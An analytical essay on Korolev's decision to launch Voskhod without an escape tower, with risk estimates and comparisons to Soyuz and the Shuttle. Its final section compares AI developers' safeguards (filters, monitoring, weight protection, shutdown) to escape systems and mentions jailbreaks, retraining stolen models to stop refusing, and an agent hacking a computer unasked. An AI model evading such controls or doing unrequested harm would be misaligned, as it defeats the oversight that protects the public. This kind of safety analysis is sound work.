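The Voskhod crew needed a launch escape system only if their booster failed early in the climb, so the risk of flying without one depended on how often similar rockets failed that early. By October 1964, OKB-1 had evidence from 128 launches of R-7 family rockets since May 1957, including missile tests, and 42 of those launches had failed.

Nine of the 42 failed only after the third stage had finished burning. All nine were Molniyas, a version with a fourth stage for sending probes to the Moon and the planets. Voskhod's 11A57 had no fourth stage, so those nine are a poor guide to its risks. The table gives the time at which each of the other 33 rockets broke up, lost control or lost thrust.

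| Year | Launches | Failures | Failures in the first 44 seconds | Seconds after liftoff, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 32, 88 |
| 1958 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 40, 88, 92, 104, about 120, 130, 245; one unknown |
| 1959 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 153, 280, end of the burn; three unknown |
| 1960 | 17 | 7 | 3 | Liftoff, 31, 38, about 300, 309, 422, end of the burn |
| 1961 | 16 | 2 | 0 | Late in the core's burn, 399 |
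| 1962 | 15 | 1 | 1 | Liftoff |
| 1963 | 19 | 3 | 1 | Liftoff, 295, 483 |
| 1964, to 6 October | 24 | 4 | 0 | 287, about 300, 340, 489 |
| Total | 128 | 33 | 7 | |

By 1964 the R-7's record had improved but was still "far from spotless", as RussianSpaceWeb puts it. In the 1950s, 16 of 37 launches failed. From the start of 1961 until Voskhod, 10 of 74 failed.

Seven rockets failed in the first 44 seconds, when Voskhod's crew would have had no rescue procedure. In six of the seven, one of the four side boosters lost thrust, blew up or tore loose. The other failed in July 1957, when an electrical fault set the missile spinning until it broke apart. The two most recent failures are the most worrying, because the R-7 was mature by then and had already carried people. In June 1962 a faulty cutoff switch shut down a side booster at liftoff, and in July 1963 a failed hydrogen peroxide pump did the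 same. Both rockets crashed near their launch pad, which Voskhod later used.

The middle of the climb had become much safer. Seven rockets failed between 44 and 156 seconds in the 1950s, but none did after that. So it matters less whether the crew had no way out for 44 seconds or until the shroud came off, because both periods contain the same five failures since 1960.

### How much the missing tower added

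The risk that a crew takes on by flying without an escape system is the product of three numbers:

added risk of death = p × u × e

The added risk to the crew is p × u × e, where p is the chance that the booster fails, u is the share of failures that fall in the uncovered interval, and e is the share of those that the crew would have survived with an escape system. If the booster fails one time in ten, 15 per cent of failures fall in the uncovered interval, and an escape system would save the crew in 80 per cent of those, the added risk is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.012, or about one crew in 83.

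The launch record gives better values for p and u, and it gives their product directly, because p × u is the chance of an early failure. Seven early failures in 128 launches is 5.5 per cent, and two in the 74 launches since 1961 is 2.7 per cent. Some of the 33 failures were missiles that flew well but missed their targets, and a crew might have survived those easily. Leaving them out would lower p and raise u by the same factor, so their product would not change.

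The value of e is much less certain. It depends partly on how much warning a failing rocket gives. The rocket that killed the dogs Chaika and Lisichka in July 1960 held together for roughly 15 seconds after its engine failed, which is plenty of time to fire a tower. A rocket that loses a side booster at liftoff gives much less warning. For a finished and tested tower, 0.8 seems reasonable, but it is probably too high for anything Kartukov could have delivered in 1964.

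| Basis for the estimate | p | u | Added risk if e is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 10% | 15% | 1.2% |
| All 128 R-7 launches | 25.8% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| The 74 launches since 1961 | 13.5% | 20% | 2.2% |

The row for launches since 1961 is the best guide, because it leaves out missiles with faults that engineers had long since corrected. If e was only 0.5, the figure falls to about 1.4 per cent. The formula ignores accidents before liftoff, which add to the risk of having no tower, and accidental firings of the tower, which reduce the benefit of having one.

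According to Drew Ex Machina, Korolev sold the mission to Khrushchev as a modification of the reliable Vostok, with only a slightly greater risk to the crew. The formula gives a rough test of that claim. If Vostok's ejection seat would have saved the pilot in half of all early failures, removing it added about 1.4 percentage points to the risk of death, which someone could call slight for an experimental flight in 1964. Korolev's description is therefore hard to call false, but it was not candid, because removing the seat also doubled the crew's chance of dying in an early booster failure. That chance was five times what it would have been with a good escape tower.

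### Five flights without a failure

No 11A57 had failed in flight before Voskhod. Drew Ex Machina counts the uncrewed test, Kosmos 47, as the fifth flight of this version, which would make Voskhod the sixth. That count matches the launch record. Four 11A57s had carried Zenit-4 spy satellites into orbit: Kosmos 22 in November 1963, then Kosmos 30, 34 and 45 in May, July and September 1964. Kosmos 47 followed on 6 October and also reached orbit.

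That was a better record than that of Gagarin's booster, the 8K72K, which had flown three times before him and failed once. But Gagarin had an ejection seat. Five successes are also much weaker evidence of reliability than they seem.

If a rocket fails with probability p on each flight, the chance of five successes in a row is (1 − p)⁵. That is 59 per cent for a rocket that fails one time in ten and 24 per cent for one that fails one time in four, so even a bad rocket would quite often match the 11A57's record. The chance falls to 5 per cent only when p reaches 45 per cent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Five clean flights therefore rule out, with the usual degree of confidence, only failure rates above 45 per cent.

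An upper bound is pessimistic, so it is a poor best guess. For a best guess, one can use a rule from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which divides the number of failures plus one by the number of trials plus two. With no failures in five flights, this gives 1/7, or 14.3 per cent.

Laplace's rule assumes that, before the first flight, every failure rate from zero to 100 per cent was equally likely. This is too pessimistic for a rocket built from parts that had been flying for years, but its estimate is very close to the 13.5 per cent failure rate for all R-7 launches since 1961. With u at 20 per cent and e at 0.8, that estimate gives an added risk of 2.3 per cent, and the upper bound of 45 per cent gives 7.2 per cent. Korolev had no good reason to believe the higher figure, but he could not have ruled it out from the flights of the 11A57 alone.

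### Which launches should count

Pooling the five flights with those of the rest of the R-7 family gives a larger sample, but an engineer at OKB-1 could have objected that the 11A57 was a very different machine from a missile that shook itself to pieces in 1958. Drew Ex Machina reports that the 11A57 included many new systems, built from the start to strict rules for rockets that would carry people.

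The objection is partly right, but it is weakest for the first 44 seconds, the part of the flight that mattered most. Encyclopedia Astronautica's *R-7* describes the family as the original missile, a core with four side boosters, to which the designers added different third stages. Only the core and side boosters burn in those 44 seconds, and the third stage is dead weight, so the differences between versions matter much less than they do later. Pooling the versions is therefore reasonable for early failures, as long as the oldest missiles are left out.

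The rules for crewed rockets may well have helped, since inspectors who check every part might catch a bad cutoff switch before launch. The two versions that carried people, the 8K72K and the 11A57, had flown 18 times between them before Voskhod without an early failure. But even a rocket with one early failure in twenty launches would have about a 40 per cent chance of making 18 flights without one. Counting only the most similar rockets therefore gives a cleaner record but a less certain estimate of the risk.

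The rocket family had also made 31 launches since July 1963 without a failure in the first 44 seconds. That was its longest such run since 1960, and it is a point in Korolev's favour. But earlier runs of 22 and 24 launches without an early failure had ended with rockets crashing near the pad, in June 1962 and July 1963.

The third stage needs a different comparison. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Voskhod launch vehicle (11A57)*, the designers borrowed it from the Molniya. Siddiqi traces its engine back further, to the second stage of the R-9A missile. Even without counting fourth-stage failures, 7 of the Molniya's 21 launches had failed, including four between February and June 1964. In one failure, a frozen fuel line stopped the third stage from starting. In another, a stuck valve left the third stage short of thrust, and in another, the rocket's control system lost power.

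All seven of these Molniyas failed more than four and a half minutes after liftoff, when Voskhod's capsule could have separated and come down by parachute. Adding the Molniya's record to the 11A57's would raise the estimate of p to 27 per cent, but the combined record would still contain no early failures. A single reliability figure is therefore not enough to judge the decision, because a booster can be quite likely to fail and still be unlikely to kill a crew for lack of an escape tower.

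Later flights allow an estimate of p that Korolev could not have made. RussianSpaceWeb counts 14 failures in all 299 launches of the 11A57, which puts p at 4.7 per cent. With the same u and e as before, the added risk is about 0.7 per cent. That rate suggests that the 11A57 was more reliable than its relatives, though most of the 299 used a newer third-stage engine than Voskhod's, and factories usually improve with practice.

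An 11A57 eventually failed in a way that Voskhod's crew could not have survived. On 3 December 1971, according to OutRocket's *Zenit-2M*, debris got into the rocket's core engines and shut them down at liftoff. The rocket, which was carrying a spy satellite, crashed near its pad at Plesetsk in northern Russia.

### Trouble with the last rockets

The record of five successes in five flights also leaves out some bad signs from the weeks before the launch. In early September, senior officials were at the launch site for a Zenit-4 satellite launch when they heard that the test capsule had crashed in Crimea. The next day, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Kosmos-47*, the satellite's rocket failed to lift off, apparently because of a fault in the core stage. Voskhod was due to launch on the same type of rocket.

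The satellite reached orbit on 13 September, and the flight was recorded as a success. A rocket that stays on the pad does not count as a launch failure. But staying on the pad would have been very dangerous for a crew, with a fault in the stage below them and no escape tower to pull them clear.

During Kosmos 47's climb on 6 October, the thrust of its third-stage engine fell by 10 per cent for three seconds and then recovered. Siddiqi takes this from Kamanin's diary and gives no cause for the drop. The ship reached its intended orbit, and six days later the crew flew on a rocket of the same type.

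The same kind of engine, the RD-0108, also had problems in ground tests. At its meeting on 9 October, the State Commission accepted that the test stands had caused them. RussianSpaceWeb similarly reports that engineers quickly traced a failed test firing to the ground equipment.

The test stand may well have been at fault, since stands have their own valves, pipes and wiring that can fail. But the commission had strong reasons to prefer that explanation, because it allowed the launch to go ahead in three days. Had the engine been at fault, the engineers would have had to find the problem and perhaps change rockets. The engine had also just lost thrust in flight for no stated reason, which should have made everyone slower to clear it. A clean firing on a different stand would have been better evidence than a plausible explanation.

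Some of these signs matter more than others to the risk of flying without an escape tower. The third stage does not start until about five minutes into the flight, when the crew had a rescue procedure, so trouble with its engine was a reason to expect a failed mission and a rough landing somewhere in the Soviet Union. The fault in the core stage was a greater threat to the crew's survival, because the core burns from liftoff. The commission could arguably accept a doubtful third stage, but it had less excuse for trusting the core after what had happened a month before.

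No one can say exactly how much the signs should have changed the estimate, because a brief loss of thrust is neither a success nor a failure. But they came from the two most recent flights of the 11A57. An engineer who looked at how the rockets had behaved would have had more doubts after the fifth flight than after the third, even though every satellite had reached orbit.

### What the safe flight proved

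Voskhod's booster worked, and the crew came home. Siddiqi quotes a hugely relieved Korolev asking whether it was really true that the crew had returned "without a single scratch", which suggests he had not thought the outcome certain.

The flight added one success to the booster's record. Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure at 1/7 (14.3 per cent) after five successful flights and 1/8 (12.5 per cent) after six. The 95 per cent upper bound on that chance fell from 45 to 39 per cent. Anyone who thought the booster too risky on 11 October had almost as much reason to think so on 13 October.

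A safe flight was likely whether the risk was small or large. Suppose two engineers disagreed about the chance of an early booster failure, one putting it at 1 per cent and the other at 10. The first would have expected the rocket to get through the dangerous period 99 times in 100, and the second 90 times in 100. An observer who thought the two estimates equally likely beforehand would, after a safe launch, favour the first engineer by only 52 to 48. A gamble with a small chance of disaster nearly always turns out well, even when taking it was a mistake.

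A failure would have been far more informative. If the booster had exploded thirty seconds after liftoff, the same observer would have favoured the second engineer by ten to one. Even then, the disaster would not have shown that Korolev had decided wrongly, because a reasonable risk can still end badly. His decision has to be judged by what he knew on the morning of the launch and what the flight was worth.

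From what he knew, the added risk was probably about 2 per cent, though any estimate between 1 and 4 per cent would have been sensible. A test pilot of the time might have accepted that for a flight that had to take place, but Yegorov was a 26-year-old doctor, and the main reason not to wait was to beat Gemini. That seems a poor reason to expose three people to a risk of this size, even though the odds were heavily in their favour.

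The cumulative risk also rises if a successful flight persuades people to take the same risk again. At 2.2 per cent a flight, the chance of losing at least one crew for lack of an escape tower is about 20 per cent over ten flights. The first nine would probably go well, and each would make the next easier to approve.

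## What later flights showed about missing protection

Voskhod 2 flew five months later, on 18 March 1965, on the same type of booster and again without a launch escape system. Pavel Belyayev commanded it, Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk, and both men came home. Korolev had waited for a successful uncrewed flight before he launched Komarov's crew, but Voskhod 2 had no fully successful test mission before it, as The Space Review's *Fifty years later* points out. Its uncrewed test ship had blown up in orbit in February.

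The lack of an escape system put the crew of each Voskhod flight at roughly a 2 per cent risk of being lost, or about 4 per cent across the two flights. No other Voskhod ever carried people, and two flights are too few to show much about whether the risk was worth taking. Soyuz has flown far more often, and some of its flights went badly wrong.

### Soyuz 1

Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over the bureau. Mishin's engineers tried three times to fly Soyuz without a crew. In November 1966 the first ship could not orient itself for the return and was lost. In December the second failed to launch, and the pad burned down. In February 1967 the third came back with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake.

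The obvious next step was a fourth test, but Leonid Brezhnev, who now led the Party, and Dmitri Ustinov both pressed for a crewed flight. No Soviet crew had flown for two years, NASA had completed ten Gemini missions in that time, and May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution were coming up. Most of the designers Mishin consulted recommended putting a crew aboard. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief at the bureau, objected that the improved heat shield needed more testing, and two generals objected at other stages. Majorities overruled all three. Kamanin, who had criticized Voskhod sharply in his diary, told the Military-Industrial Commission on 25 March that he had full confidence in the ship, explaining, "We believe Mishin."

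Komarov took off alone on 23 April 1967. A second ship with three men was due to follow and dock with his, but one of his solar panels failed to open and a sensor he needed for steering fogged up. The second launch did not go ahead. The next day Komarov aligned the ship correctly and re-entered the atmosphere, but his parachutes failed.

A small parachute opened as planned but failed to pull the main one from its container. According to the official inquiry, the higher air pressure inside the cabin had squeezed the container and jammed the main parachute. The reserve then opened beneath the small parachute, which was still attached, and tangled with it. The capsule hit the ground at 40 metres a second, killing Komarov. The Space Review also gives an unofficial explanation, which Boris Chertok published in the 1990s. In that version, factory workers had baked the heat shield without covers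 on the parachute containers, which left the inside walls rough and sticky. Under either explanation, the second ship had the same fault, so the broken solar panel probably saved three lives.

None of the three attempted test flights could have exposed the parachute fault. One ship never reached the point of opening a parachute normally, one never flew, and the hole in the third let the pressure equalise. At least four drop tests had gone well. The men who objected to the launch were right that the ship was unready, but even they never suspected the parachute, whose failure killed the pilot. That is a good reason to insist on a complete test flight instead of arguing over each part in turn.

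Soyuz 1 had an escape tower, but it could not have helped Komarov, so the flight provides little evidence about the first 44 seconds of Voskhod's launch. It supports Korolev's decision to stop for a month in 1964 when a capsule crashed in Crimea. It also partly fits the Voskhod pattern, because Mishin skipped the safeguard of a successful uncrewed flight, which The Space Review calls a "basic and cardinal rule" of the period. The reserve parachute was another safeguard, but it could work only if the main system first released the small parachute, so a single fault disabled both the main and reserve parachutes.

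### Soyuz 11

Georgy Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev were returning from the first space station, Salyut 1, on 30 June 1971. When their capsule separated from the rest of the ship, a valve opened high above the atmosphere and let the air out. They had no pressure suits because, as on Voskhod, three men in suits would not fit. The capsule landed normally under automatic control, but all three men were dead.

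Pressure suits would very probably have saved the Soyuz 11 crew when their cabin lost pressure in 1971, since everything else worked. Korolev had defended flying without suits on the ground that no Vostok had ever lost pressure. That argument had become stronger by 1971, because none of the 17 Soviet crewed flights before Soyuz 11 had had such a leak.

After the accident, Soviet engineers again had to choose between carrying a third cosmonaut and giving the crew suits, and this time they chose the suits. They cut the crew to two, which had also been possible on Voskhod in 1964, and Soyuz did not carry three people again until 1980. According to RussianSpaceWeb, from Soyuz 12 onwards they also saved weight by removing the aerodynamic cover from the escape tower, which helped make room for the suits and other safety equipment.

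These four men are the only people who have died on a Soyuz flight, and all died on the way down. On this evidence, Korolev was right to prioritize the landing system over the escape tower, and the decision to fly without suits looks worse than it did at the time.

### The launches that failed

There have been 155 crewed Soyuz launches through Soyuz MS-29, which lifted off on 14 July 2026: 38 of the early versions, 15 of Soyuz T, 33 of Soyuz TM, 42 of the TMA series and 27 of Soyuz MS. The total excludes flights without a crew but includes one attempt that ended in a fire on the pad before liftoff. It should not change until 2027, when RussianSpaceWeb lists the next two crewed launches.

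Three of the 155 failed, or about one in 52. All six people aboard lived.

| Date | Crew | When the booster failed | What got the crew clear | The same failure on Voskhod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 1975 | Vasili Lazarev, Oleg Makarov | While the third stage was running | The capsule separated by itself | Probably survivable |
| 26 September 1983 | Vladimir Titov, Gennady Strekalov | On the pad, before liftoff | The escape rocket | Fatal |
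| 11 October 2018 | Aleksei Ovchinin, Nick Hague | Just after the side boosters separated | Small motors on the shroud | Doubtful |

Only the 1983 crew needed the escape rocket itself. Evans (2013), in *'We Were Swearing!' Thirty Years Since Russia's Brush With Disaster*, reports that a fuel valve failed to close properly about a minute and a half before liftoff, and propellant spilled onto the pad and caught fire. The cosmonauts couldn't see the fire because they had no window. They felt two waves of vibration, which Titov at first attributed to the wind.

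The fire burned through the wiring that should have triggered the escape system, and the crew had no switch of their own. The system could now be fired only by radio command from a station about 30 kilometres away. Two controllers in separate rooms each had to receive a code word and press a button within five seconds of the other. The designers had wanted to make an accidental firing nearly impossible because the Soviet programme had already suffered from one. The procedure took about ten seconds, while flames climbed the rocket.

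The escape motors then burned for four seconds and carried the capsule up to about 900 metres. The rocket collapsed and exploded three or four seconds after the capsule left, according to The Space Review's *Something goes boom in the night*, though Evans cites estimates from two to six seconds. Titov and Strekalov landed alive by parachute about four kilometres away.

On Voskhod this fire would have killed everyone aboard, because three men could not have climbed out and got down a gantry in ten seconds.

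Voskhod could have handled the kind of failure that happened in 1975. The Soyuz carrying Lazarev, the Air Force doctor whom Kamanin had wanted in Voskhod's third seat, had dropped its escape tower minutes before the failure, so the capsule separated, fell back and landed in a remote part of Siberia. OKB-1 had planned the same procedure for Voskhod during that part of the climb. The descent would have been brutal in either ship. The Soyuz designers expected the crew to endure up to 21 times normal gravity after a failure 400 seconds into the flight.

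The 2018 case is harder to judge. Ovchinin and Hague's rocket had also dropped its escape tower, but only seconds earlier, and the shroud was still on. Early Soyuz crews had no immediate way to escape during the short gap between dropping the tower and dropping the shroud. For Soyuz T, engineers put two pairs of solid-fuel motors on the shroud to cover that gap, which let them drop the heavy tower at 123 seconds instead of 160. Ovchinin and Hague needed those motors nearly four decades after Soyuz T began carrying crews. At the same point in the climb, a Voskhod crew would have had a procedure but nothing to pull them out of the shroud, though they would at least have been high enough to have some time.

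If all 155 crews had flown with only Voskhod's protection, one would certainly have died at launch and a second might have. That is 0.6 or 1.3 per cent of flights. The lower figure is close to the 0.7 per cent added risk that the 11A57's full record implies, although with only one fatal case the match is partly luck. All these figures are below the 2 per cent that a careful engineer would have estimated in October 1964. Some of the difference is because later crews flew on better boosters than Korolev had.

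The flights also help estimate the share of crews that a working escape system would save, which was the hardest number to estimate. RussianSpaceWeb lists three uncrewed lunar ships that escape systems pulled clear of failing Proton rockets between 1967 and 1969. Given these cases and the 1983 rescue, 80 per cent seems reasonable for a finished system. The 1983 rescue succeeded too narrowly to justify a much higher figure.

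### What the escape system cost

RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse* describes how the escape system killed three people on the ground in December 1966. The second uncrewed Soyuz was due to launch on the 14th. At ignition, automatic checks found a fault in one of the side boosters and shut the engines down. The rocket looked stable, so the launch team went back out to secure it, and Mishin walked close enough to touch the frost on its side.

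Controllers had switched off most of the rocket, but its gyroscopes were still spinning from momentum. The escape system still had power because it was meant to protect a crew on the pad as well as in flight. A gyroscope holds its direction relative to the stars while the Earth turns underneath it, and after 27 minutes the Earth had turned nearly seven degrees. This produced the same signal as a rocket tipping over, so the escape system fired.

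The capsule flew off and landed safely under its parachute. The explosive charges that cut it loose also cut the ship's coolant pipes and set fire to the coolant, and the pumps kept supplying the fire with more. The fire spread slowly for about two minutes, which gave most people time to run, and then the rocket exploded. Major Leonid Korostylev took shelter behind a concrete wall and suffocated. Two conscripts died after officers sent them to check the passages under the pad.

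The engineers had a warning three days earlier, when a live test of the escape system at another site cut the same pipes and started the same kind of fire. That fire did little damage because the test ship's peroxide tanks were empty and its pumps were off. Nobody followed up, because the launch was close and the engineers thought the escape rockets were very unlikely to fire on the pad. The State Commission also knew that tests of the escape system would not finish until January, but it saw no obstacle to launching an uncrewed ship before then.

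So the people who built the safeguard took the same kind of gamble Korolev had taken when he launched Voskhod without one. They knew about a gap, had a date to meet and faced a failure that seemed unlikely.

The three deaths the escape system caused in 1966 are a strong argument against rushing a safeguard into use, but a weak one against having it, because engineers could fix the fault. A simple count of lives ignores this and makes the system look barely worthwhile, since the escape rocket saved two people in 1983 and the shroud motors saved two in 2018. After the 1966 accident, engineers arranged to disarm the system by remote control after an aborted launch, blocked its flight commands until liftoff, put self-closing valves on the coolant pipes and later replaced the coolant with one that would not burn. They tested the changes in a live firing on 12 April 1967. False alarms remained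 possible, and in April 1968 the system on an uncrewed lunar ship fired by mistake during a launch.

### The Space Shuttle

Unlike the Soviet Union, NASA moved away from launch escape systems. Its Mercury and Apollo capsules had escape towers, but the Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, did not. The first four Shuttle flights each carried two pilots, who had ejection seats. The fifth carried four people, and NASA stopped using the seats because, as on Voskhod, there was no practical way to fit one for each member of a larger crew. From then on, Shuttle crews had no means of escape during the roughly two minutes when the two solid-fuel boosters were burning.

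On 28 January 1986, during the 25th Shuttle flight, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of *Challenger*'s boosters, and the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. All seven people aboard died.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and the managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

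NASA's management put the chance of failure for the main engines alone at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, that special care might get the figure below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets had not carried people, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

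The Shuttle flew 135 times in all and was lost twice, the second time during reentry in 2003. That is about 1 loss in 68 flights, close to the engineers' estimate. The 24 safe flights before the loss of *Challenger* had done little to settle the argument about the risk, just as five had shown little about the 11A57.

Whether an escape system seems worth carrying depends on the estimated risk of failure. A manager who believed the Shuttle would fail once in 100,000 flights could honestly conclude that it didn't need ejection seats or an escape tower. If the rate is one in 100, leaving them out is a serious decision. The Shuttle is a poor fit for the Voskhod pattern because NASA's managers had convinced themselves that they didn't need an escape system, whereas Korolev knew he needed a tower and launched without one.

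Feynman also described how Shuttle officials came to accept known weaknesses. The rubber rings that sealed the booster joints had partly eroded on earlier flights, although they were not designed to erode at all. One ring eroded through a third of its radius, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. But each Shuttle came back, and officials treated each return as an argument for launching the next one, so that, in Feynman's words, "obvious weaknesses are accepted again and again".

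An escape system that pulled the whole cabin away might have saved all seven of *Challenger*'s crew, while the ejection seats of the early flights could have helped two at most. The cabin came out of the breakup largely in one piece, and NASA's medical investigators concluded that the forces on the crew at that moment were probably not enough to kill them. They died when the cabin hit the ocean more than two and a half minutes later, if not before. A flame showed on the side of the booster about 14 seconds before the breakup, and the booster's internal pressure began to fall soon afterwards. Nobody on the ground or aboard recognised the problem in time, so an escape system would have had to detect it and fire by itself. Such a system would have given the crew a fair chance, but the Shuttle had none, and it gave them no way to get out of the falling cabin either.

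### What NASA now requires

NASA's current technical standard for crewed spacecraft on its missions (NASA, 2023) requires them to be able to abort "from the launch pad until Earth-orbit insertion" if the rocket loses control or all thrust. The spacecraft must monitor the rocket and start the abort automatically when it detects a coming catastrophe. The crew and ground controllers must each also be able to start an abort, which Titov and Strekalov could not do from their seats in 1983.

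To justify the rule, NASA counts three crewed launch vehicles that failed catastrophically, one Shuttle and two Soyuz, and attributes the survival of both Soyuz crews to their abort systems. The count omits the 2018 Soyuz failure, probably because NASA copied the text from an older directive. NASA also concedes that some failures give no warning and that no abort system can save every crew.

NASA requires that a crew be able to escape a failing booster at every point in the climb, however good the booster's record. Neither Voskhod nor the Shuttle after its fourth flight would have met this standard.

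## AI safeguards and the rules on when they must be ready

NASA sets crew safety requirements for the companies that build its crewed spacecraft, but AI developers mostly write their own safety rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets out which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Whether one of them has repeated Korolev's choice depends partly on what it promised in its framework, and each has left itself some room to release a model without the promised safeguards.

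### What each safeguard does when something goes wrong

If someone asks a model for help making a dangerous virus, it will usually refuse, because its developer has trained it on many similar requests and rewarded it for refusing. But people keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request that get a trained model to answer anyway.

Filters for those cases are separate AI models, usually smaller ones, that read the request and the answer. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (2026) describes filters the company was planning in October 2024. They would score an answer repeatedly as the model wrote it, so they could stop the answer before the user had the useful part.

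Filters also block innocent users. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may have to review the flagged action, and if a program calls the model directly, its task will stop. Stricter filters annoy more customers, so developers have a commercial reason to loosen them.

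Some customers, such as vaccine researchers, need answers that a filter would block. Developers can vet these customers and relax the filters for them. Vetting also allows staged access, in which a developer gives a new model to a small, selected group while building the safeguards for everyone else.

Monitoring happens after the user has the answer, when other models search the records for misuse that the filters missed. Anthropic planned to have a model that is cheap to run scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, the check can be much more thorough than filtering, but it comes too late to block the answer. The developer can still close the account and retrain its filters to catch the method that got past them.

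Closing an account limits how often someone can try to get past a filter, though it does not undo any harm. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and attempts are independent. Someone who tries 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance is only 2 per cent. If the same person can open fifty accounts, the chance returns to 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a good filter is much weaker without monitoring.

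Filters, monitoring and bans are part of the developer's service, not the model, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. The thief can also retrain it to stop refusing. Developers therefore restrict access to the weights. Anthropic planned to require approval from more than one person, grant access only temporarily and plant fake weights to catch intruders. A developer that publishes its weights chooses to give up filters, monitoring and bans.

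As a last resort, a developer can switch a model off for everyone. This works only while the developer controls every copy, and it cannot take back dangerous answers the model has already given.

An agent can also do harm that nobody requested, such as breaking into a computer to finish its task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company now watches for this in its own research. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an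 order to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The shutdown is quick, but up to an hour can pass before anybody orders it. The controllers who saved Titov and Strekalov in 1983 needed about ten seconds and only just succeeded. An hour may be soon enough to interrupt a slow theft of data, but it is a long time to leave a model that is good at hacking running. Like an escape tower, the monitoring is also a burden when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI says it uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches.

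### Which safeguards resemble an escape tower

OpenAI sorts its safeguards into three groups. Alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, makes harmful actions less likely. Monitoring detects them, and security limits what the model can access. The table applies the same idea to the safeguards above, where any harmful answer or action by the model counts as a failure.

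| Safeguard | What it does about a failure | Closest equivalent on a rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Makes it less likely | A reliable booster |
| Filters | Stop the answer or action before it does harm | The escape motors |
| Monitoring | Detects it, often afterwards | The sensors that detect a failing booster |
| Account bans | Stop the same person from trying again | None |
| Protection of the weights | Keeps the model where the other safeguards work | None |
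| Withdrawal | Ends all further use | Grounding the rocket |

Customers see only the combined result of training and filters, so a developer could reasonably count filters as part of its product's reliability. The distinction between the two still matters when a safeguard is late. A developer that releases a well-trained model without filters is relying on the training alone, as Korolev relied on the booster. A developer that has monitoring but no quick way to act on an alarm is like a rocket that has sensors to detect a failure but no escape motors to pull the crew away.

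The safeguards may also fail together. On Soyuz 1, one fault disabled both the main and the reserve parachute. Similarly, a good enough jailbreak might get past both a model's safety training and its filters.

The comparison with a rocket is weakest in two places. People search for ways around a model's safeguards, whereas a booster fails by accident, so a first month without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety than five good launches. But an AI developer can add a filter or close a loophole after release, while nobody could have fitted an escape tower to Voskhod after liftoff.

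### What must be ready before public release

All three frameworks rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model, and a model that falls below the threshold does not yet need the stronger safeguards. The developer then relies on an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm.

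An inability argument is good as long as it is true, but it gets harder to make as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

OpenAI has the simplest rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field, such as biology, to have adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out the Critical safeguards when it published the framework in April 2025, so it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its first model at that level was Astra, which it released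 in September 2026.

The weak point of requiring "adequate" safeguards is that OpenAI decides for itself whether they are adequate. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 framework, objects that the framework generally does not set a level of assurance. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks and one that stops 99.99 per cent could both pass.

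According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a "safety case" before the company deploys a model broadly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. This approach can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw when drawing up the rules. But it also makes a missing safeguard harder for outsiders to spot, because the company can argue that some other measure makes up for it.

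Anthropic has changed its rules the most. It used to list the safeguards for each level of capability and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. It dropped that structure in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists the company's plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another.

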